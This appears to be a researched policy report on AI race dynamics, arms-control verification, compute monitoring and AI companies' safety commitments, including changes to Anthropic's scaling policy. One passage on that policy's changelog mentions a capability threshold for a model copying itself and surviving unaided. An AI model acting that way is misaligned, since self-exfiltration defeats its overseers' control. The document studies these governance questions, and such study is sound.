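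### Two firms that can respond to each other

In the models above, companies choose once, but real companies can change speed when they see what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, takes this into account. It appeared in September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

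Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms are safe while both are at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, or the rate at which this disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold.

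A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β. Each firm discounts future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold. If they pace, each advances at speed *g* forever, with no risk. Profits grow at *g*(α − β), and each firm is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If they race, profits grow faster but the firms may not survive. Each is worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) times its current annual profit, where λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual pattern of risk does. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

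In one example, the discount rate is 0.3 a year, α − β is 0.2, and safety advances at half the top speed, so *g* is 0.5. Pacing makes each firm worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1), or 5, times its current annual profit. Racing makes it worth 1 / (0.1 + λ) times that profit. The two values are equal when λ is 0.1, roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster in each year of racing.

That comparison assumes the firms choose together. When they choose separately, pacing or racing lasts only if it is an equilibrium. The paper shows that 0.1 is also the lowest hazard at which permanent pacing can be an equilibrium. At lower hazards, a firm that starts racing earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does, and so more than it would by pacing.

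Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. When both firms slow down, each gives up growth from its own progress but also avoids some of the damage from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone doesn't avoid that damage, because its rival keeps racing. In the example, if α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the higher cutoff is 0.15.

| Effective hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
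|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.12 | 5 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Pacing |

At 0.12 both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's simulations of this middle region, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then races again. It earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. Its slowdown brings only a short period of safety because the rival never slows. In this region the firms face something close to an assurance game, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

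Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth while they wait for it. If *g* were 0.9 and the hazard above the threshold were constant, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.03. Higher risk also makes pacing easier to sustain, as does greater patience if the hazard rises during a race.

Even so, these firms would hold back only when the hazard is alarmingly high. In the model, the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a risk that the rest of society would find intolerable. Waiting also makes them less likely to hold back. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, a pause takes so long and exposes the firms to so much danger that they keep racing, even when they would have paced themselves from the threshold.

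The paper then assumes that rivals can see a new capability only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm could race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot easily close. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.12, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 2.4 years. At 0.105, just above the lower cutoff, the maximum is about six months. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

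This result differs from the claim by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because their model has teams choose only once. A team that learns of a close rival can then respond only by cutting its own precautions. Firms that interact repeatedly can speed up if a rival does, and the prospect of that response deters them from sprinting in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, report on their internal progress.

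In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, some restraint is always possible. If news of a stop travels too slowly, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's initial belief that its rival is rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with intermediate trust the firms may either stop at once or race to the end.

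### How people behaved in an experimental race

The formal models show what rational players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race played online for money. They recruited 471 people and analysed the decisions of 338, in 172 pairs.

Each player took the role of a technology company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share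 of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum set for each pair at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Players chose Unsafe in 56.4 per cent of rounds at the higher risk and 55.8 per cent at the lower, a difference of less than 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers also expected players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not. In a version added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of rounds. This was about a third of a standard deviation higher than in the other versions and only just statistically significant.

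The rules may explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum is 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The player then earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. A rival who expects this has good reason to play Unsafe too.

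When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players copied one another. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In more detailed versions of that analysis, they were a little under twice as high. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

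The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two full analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. There is therefore stronger evidence that people match a rival's corner-cutting than that falling behind leads them to cut corners.

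It is unclear how much of this applies to companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the models in this section are about disasters that hit everyone. The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds over about twenty minutes. A company has lawyers, investors and a reputation to protect, which could make it more careful, but it also competes for a far larger prize. Fernández Domingos and Han mention most of these limits and say their analysis shows associations rather than causes.

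### Is AI development really a race of this kind?

Some critics think the race models misdescribe AI. They argue that a catastrophe would hit the winner too, that coming first may be worth little, and that customers reward safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, offer a useful way to weigh these arguments. Writing when all three worked at OpenAI, they identified five things that make a company more willing to develop AI carefully, and each corresponds to a number in a simple game. Suppose a company sees its payoffs like this:

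| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company is careless | 9 | 4 |

The first factor is trust, the probability the company gives to its rival being careful. The others are the company's four possible payoffs: 10 if both companies are careful, 2 if only it is careful, 9 if only it is careless, and 4 if both are careless. With these payoffs, care is the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If a liability law cut the payoff for being careless alone from 9 to 7, care would be the better choice at any trust level above 40 per cent. But if winning were so valuable that this payoff rose to 13, carelessness would be the better choice at every level of trust, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

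The danger of a shared catastrophe gives each competitor a reason to be careful. *Against Racing to AGI* goes further and concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because international cooperation would bring most of the benefits with much less risk. That may be a good reason for states to negotiate, but no state can bring about cooperation alone. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms prefer pacing but may still race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fear of catastrophe doesn't stop a company that expects others to go ahead regardless.

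As the model by Roussel and colleagues showed, the game also depends on how much harm the players expect. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. The prospect of a shared catastrophe will hardly deter company leaders who think the chance is small.

The advantage of coming first is less certain than race models usually assume. An early company may secure scarce chips, data and staff, and win customers who then find it hard to switch. A later one can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and wait to see what customers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues cite work that finds late entrants often do better. They analyse pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but say they are not predicting that AI will be like that.

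In the 2013 model, which has a finish line, a small prize for coming first would remove much of the pressure to race. A small prize would help less if companies are competing to stay ahead year after year. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no finish line and still race when the hazard is low, because a more capable product earns more at every moment. But Askell and colleagues note that one company can come to dominate such contests, and a leader with a wide margin has less reason to trade safety for speed.

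Other industries offer good support for the argument that safety sells. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize companies for their failures. The same forces act on AI companies, but only to the extent that developers bear the harm they cause. They may also act too late if the technology advances faster than courts and regulators can respond.

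Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and even specialists struggle to judge how safe a complex AI model is. A buyer who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one has no reason to pay the careful one more. A company deciding whether to slow down has much the same difficulty judging from outside whether its rival is taking care.

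## Verification: why parties refuse deals they cannot check

A state or company that cannot see whether a rival is keeping an agreement may refuse to sign, even if it would have kept its own side. It risks being the only one to hold back, and it knows a rival is more likely to cheat if nobody would notice for a while. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. How good verification has to be depends largely on how long cheating can go on before the others find out and respond.

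### How long cheating can stay hidden

Suppose two states face the same prisoner's dilemma every period, forever. In each period, a state gets R if both show restraint, P if neither does, and T if it cheats while the other shows restraint. A payoff in the next period counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. The other state detects cheating after L periods and then abandons restraint for good, so both get P from then on.

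Permanent restraint is worth R / (1 − δ). Cheating brings T for L periods and P in every period after that, which is worth (T − δ^L (T − P)) / (1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains per period before discovery, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls afterwards. If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the fraction is one half. With δ at 0.9, the deal can then survive a detection lag of up to six periods.

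| Periods before discovery | δ^L | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 30 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 38.7 | 30 |

Suppose a state that would never cheat gets 0 in each period when it holds back and the other state cheats. With a detection lag of seven periods, signing a deal with a cheat is worth 4.8 to the honest state, while staying out is worth 10. It should sign only if it thinks the other state is at least 21 per cent likely to be honest. If holding back alone does real damage, so that the payoff in those periods is −5 instead of 0, the required probability rises to 61 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh use similar reasoning to derive a limit on how long a firm can hide a new capability.

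L runs until the other side responds, which may be long after it has noticed. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that this is typical because Washington is so keen to protect the process that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

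### What inspectors learn besides compliance

If cheating were detected immediately, L would be zero and the condition would hold however large the temptation, because R is larger than P. States could come close to immediate detection by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state, such as where its defences are thin.

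In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can respond with war or an arms race. For a deal to hold, monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 60 per cent chance of detection, but any access giving more than a 40 per cent chance would reveal where to strike. No level of inspection then works, although both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. If a less revealing method raised the safe limit to 70 per cent, inspections with a 60 to 70 per cent chance of detection would work.

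Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an example of a state that resisted inspection although it had little to hide. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The office responsible for concealing those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

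Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals could check on construction through spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have tracked the change. Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its low military stocks, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

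Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so we cannot tell from them how often the trade-off is decisive. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a treaty only because the other side refuses the inspections that would satisfy those hawks.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

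Governments sometimes sign agreements they cannot check. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and his administration thought they had little military value. If that was right, the payoff from cheating (T) would be barely above the payoff from mutual compliance (R).

The Soviet government evidently valued biological weapons more. In the 1970s it expanded its programme behind Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments began to grasp the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain, 14 years after the convention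 took effect. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The technology helps to explain why the secret lasted. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), as summarised in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), identifies two properties of technology with both civilian and military uses that matter for arms control: how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Biology is difficult on both counts. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons agents, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

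From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol to add checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. States would have declared relevant facilities, accepted visits to them and allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify or deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States also worried about its biodefence work and about export controls, which several developing countries wanted to loosen. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference reviewing the convention adjourned for a year.

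Mahley's objections fit Coe and Vaynman's account closely, since he thought the visits were unlikely to catch a cheat but would reveal too much about countries that complied. Secrecy about biodefence was a real concern. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American scientists had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which officials described as defensive research. But the dispute over export controls was about trade, and better inspection methods would not have settled it.

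Some technologies with civilian uses can still be inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants. Their task is easier than inspecting for biological weapons would be, because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of particular ingredients that a plant has to account for, while a bacterial culture can be regrown from a vial.

Verification returned to the Biological Weapons Convention's agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement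 "the whole process risks imploding". The verification clauses delegates were finishing in August concern what future discussions should cover, so the convention would still have no inspectors even if the December session succeeds.

### Missiles that could be counted

Nuclear weapons were easier to limit where the limits applied to large objects. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley recalls that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

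Satellites then made some inspections unnecessary. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972, succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the arrival of satellites that could count missile silos.

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty of 1987 travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides instead agreed to give inspectors access to one production site and a sensor there that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.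 The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

The last agreement of this kind was New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The parties paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023, while the limits were still in force, Russia suspended both inspections and data exchanges. President Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms talks, but said Russia would still respect the limits, according to Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

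Without inspections, American officials became less sure that Russia was keeping to New START's limits. In their compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of that year. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no American reply. A senior American official said the next day that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, according to RFE/RL. The INF Treaty and two agreements on conventional forces and observation flights in Europe had already broken down.

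New START's inspections worked for years, and Russia stopped them for reasons other than their failure. Verification can make a deal possible between states that want one, but it can't ensure that they will continue to want it.

### What outsiders can check in AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that a party's declared computing is what the party says it is, and confirming that the party has no large amount of undeclared computing elsewhere. Both rely on frontier AI needing thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies make and which use a lot of electricity.

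Chips are the easiest part to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the memory those processors need. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to a monitored building. Existing chips are harder to trace. Public sources tie 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and the paper estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

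Larger data centres are easier for inspectors to find. Researchers often measure their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite pictures. One automated test found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be deliberately hidden, though this would be difficult at the larger end.

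Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful about detecting small sites. Sixteen H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night, and among measured buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 per cent had a load nearly as steady as a computing site's. A utility in British Columbia has already done something similar to find hidden cannabis farms of about this size, which were stealing 850 gigawatt-hours a year. It cut the theft by more than 80 per cent, partly by comparing the power entering each line with the power recorded by the meters on that line.

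A careful evader would put its chips behind a larger customer's electricity meter. Parshall estimates that finding a network of chips hidden this way would in many cases take about 30,000 inspections, roughly the number that the American workplace safety agency carries out each year. A government could plausibly do that many to find private cheats on its own territory. But a foreign government would depend on records from the state it suspected, which could falsify them.

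Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what it is doing, because chips that run existing models for customers can also train new ones. The power the chips draw gives some clues. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test that catches most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise still went undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it required 93 per cent more computing for the same result. A day's delay would be short compared with a training run that lasts months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further by restricting the connections between chips, so that they could run existing models but not easily train new ones.

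Algorithms leave much less to inspect. A better training method can exist in a few files or in a researcher's head, and it reduces the number of chips a violator needs. Parshall calculates that a very large run would now take about 20,000 H100s working for two years, and estimates that algorithms are becoming three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same run would need about 740 chips after three years. If a treaty slowed progress to 50 per cent a year, the run would still need only about 5,900 chips after three years, fewer than satellites can reliably find.

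A model that a company keeps for its own use is also hard to assess from outside. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more computing power for each answer, so a limit on training would not cover the change. Outside evaluators working within the company could see more.

Late discovery may also matter more in AI than in the repeated game, where a cheat who is caught goes back to receiving the payoff P. A state that has finished training a forbidden model can copy it and keep using it. If a few months of cheating bring a lasting lead, the threat to abandon restraint afterwards does not deter cheating, so inspectors would have to find the training run while it was still under way.

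### How soon it could work

Researchers disagree more about when inspectors could see what they need to see than about what that is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Its plan requires special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research advances substantially. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

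The hard technical problem is proving what a chip has computed without revealing the model or its data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the relevant technology still needs research before regulators could rely on it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which had Chinese and Western contributors, likewise reports that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

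Optimists think states need not wait. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes crude limits on data centres, such as wiping their memory every few minutes. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to get round them.

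AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a verification method that needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with access to the buildings, staff messages, code and computing records. The essay argues that the companies would lose little secrecy, because staff change jobs, companies are easy to hack and rivals already steal much of what they want.

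That answers the worry about trade secrets better than the worry about security. The essay also suggests that a state denied access could sabotage its rival's training runs, and inspectors who had read the code and walked through the data centres would know how to do it. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. The inspectors' access would resemble the access to missile plants that the United States proposed and then could not accept. Inspectors inside known companies would also need a separate way to find hidden projects.

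Daley, who is more sceptical, expects better technology to make it easier both to detect violations and to uncover secrets. AI that can spot a forbidden training run can also infer military secrets from the same data. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and gives opponents of the deal grounds to demand more access. He recommends that the two countries start joint tests of what each method detects and what it leaks before their negotiating positions harden.

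Leaders can still announce principles without settling how to verify them. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Harack and colleagues consider rules on AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to check and expect only limited verification of them even after five years of work.

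## Commitment: why promises of restraint are weakened or withdrawn

Inspectors can check whether a company is keeping a promise today, but not whether it will want to keep it next year. Restraint may be the company's best plan when it makes the promise, but no longer when the time comes to act. Economists call this time inconsistency.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows how the problem arises even for a government that wants only the public good. In one example, the government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, so its best plan is to announce that it will build no dams there. But people know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be worth the cost. They build, and army engineers put up the dams. A law against building on the plain would have left everyone better off.

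The government in this story is honest and looks ahead, but it errs by choosing the best action at each moment. People decide whether to build based on what they expect the government to do. By the time it acts, they have already decided, so it treats the houses as fixed and ignores how expectations about its policy affected the decision to build. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once a drug exists, society gains by letting anyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would develop fewer drugs. Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, partly for this work.

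An AI company is in a similar position when it promises to stop at a danger threshold. Suppose the promise earns it 20 in trust from staff, customers and governments, and it has a one-in-five chance of ever reaching the threshold. The model that crosses the threshold will probably be its best product yet, with rivals close behind, so stopping would cost it 60 in lost profit. Continuing would bring an expected loss of 30 from accidents, so stopping would leave the company 30 worse off than continuing.

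| What the company does | What it expects to gain |
|---|---|
| Makes no promise | 0 |
| Promises, and is certain to keep its word | 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 14 |
| Promises, but would go on at the threshold | 20 if others believe it, 0 if they do not |

At the start, the company would want to bind itself, because a believable promise is worth 14 to it. At the threshold, it already has the 20 and would gain 30 by continuing. If everyone can foresee this, nobody trusts the promise and the company gets nothing for it. The company will keep its word only if it would lose more than 30 by breaking it, for instance because its best engineers would leave.

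### What the companies promised

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels, each with the safeguards that models of a given capability would need (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling* said that Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally and would like every frontier developer to adopt something similar.

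Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A footnote, in place since October 2024, qualified that commitment. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate.

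Other companies wrote similar exceptions into their main text. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It reasoned that its precautions would protect society only if every relevant developer took them.

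An exception of this kind lets the least careful company free all the others from their promises. If a company has four rivals, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one does is 59 per cent.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and gave up the general promise to pause. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes the change to a collective-action problem: if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened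 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and that many now expected Anthropic to make some effort but do little that would interfere with its business plans.

Anthropic's explanation and the critics' are both compatible with the record. A lone pause would have had the same drawback in 2023, when the company made the promise, but it then hoped that its rivals would adopt similar policies, making its own restraint less of a disadvantage and more useful. They did publish frameworks, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind left themselves room to do less if others did less. Time inconsistency would lead us to expect a withdrawal as the danger threshold came closer. Anthropic wrote that the situation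 it feared, a lone pause while others continued, had not yet arisen, so nobody saw what it would have done under the old promise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that the company still showed restraint after withdrawing the promise, postponing a training run by at least six weeks.

### Moving the threshold

A company can also weaken a promise by changing what triggers it or what it requires. The changelog published with Anthropic's policy contains several examples. In October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That May, eight days before releasing its first model under its third-level security standard,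 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to withstand.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026. The company no longer counts the threshold as crossed if overall progress stays steady or slows, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. This threshold now determines when several of the company's other obligations apply.

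Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. It argued, for example, that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger that the third-level standard addressed. Some revisions added obligations, such as a new threshold in 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company changed its policy because it learned something or because it wanted to back out of a commitment, since companies tend to learn the most about what their tests measure, and have the most to gain from changing them, as they approach a threshold.

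### How well companies kept voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records promises to test systems before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The commitments did not require any company to stop at a danger threshold. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that no binding American rules ensured companies would follow through.

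In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. In the published version, OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and the average was 54 per cent (52 per cent in an earlier version). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

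A zero means a company disclosed nothing that earned points. It may still have had good security without disclosing it, since describing defences can help a thief. A high score shows that a company reported its precautions, which is weaker evidence than an inspection. The study also cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour, because it does not compare these companies with similar ones that made no promises.

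The commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks clearly specified the capability level at which the company would pause development, which was the hardest part of what the companies had promised.

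SaferAI graded what companies wrote, and Wang and colleagues graded what companies disclosed about their conduct. Neither study tested whether a company would stop when stopping was expensive.

### Promises that depend on others

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that takes effect only if named others act too. The payoffs from the repeated game used earlier to discuss verification help show what this changes. Two companies each get 3 if both stop and 1 if both continue. If only one stops, it gets 0 and its rival gets 5.

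Now suppose each company can sign a pledge that commits it to stop only if the other also signs. If only one signs, both continue and neither falls behind. Suppose also that signing lowers a company's payoff by 0.2, because of legal work and awkward questions from investors.

| | Rival signs | Rival does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Company signs | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Company does not sign | 1 | 1 |

This is an assurance game. The company should sign if it thinks its rival is more than 10 per cent likely to sign. A threshold pledge extends the idea to larger groups. Like many treaties, it takes effect once a set number of parties have signed.

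The pledge removes the fear of stopping alone, but once both companies have signed, each is still tempted to continue secretly and get 5. The table is therefore accurate only if something makes them keep their word.

Anthropic's current policy includes conditional commitments for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

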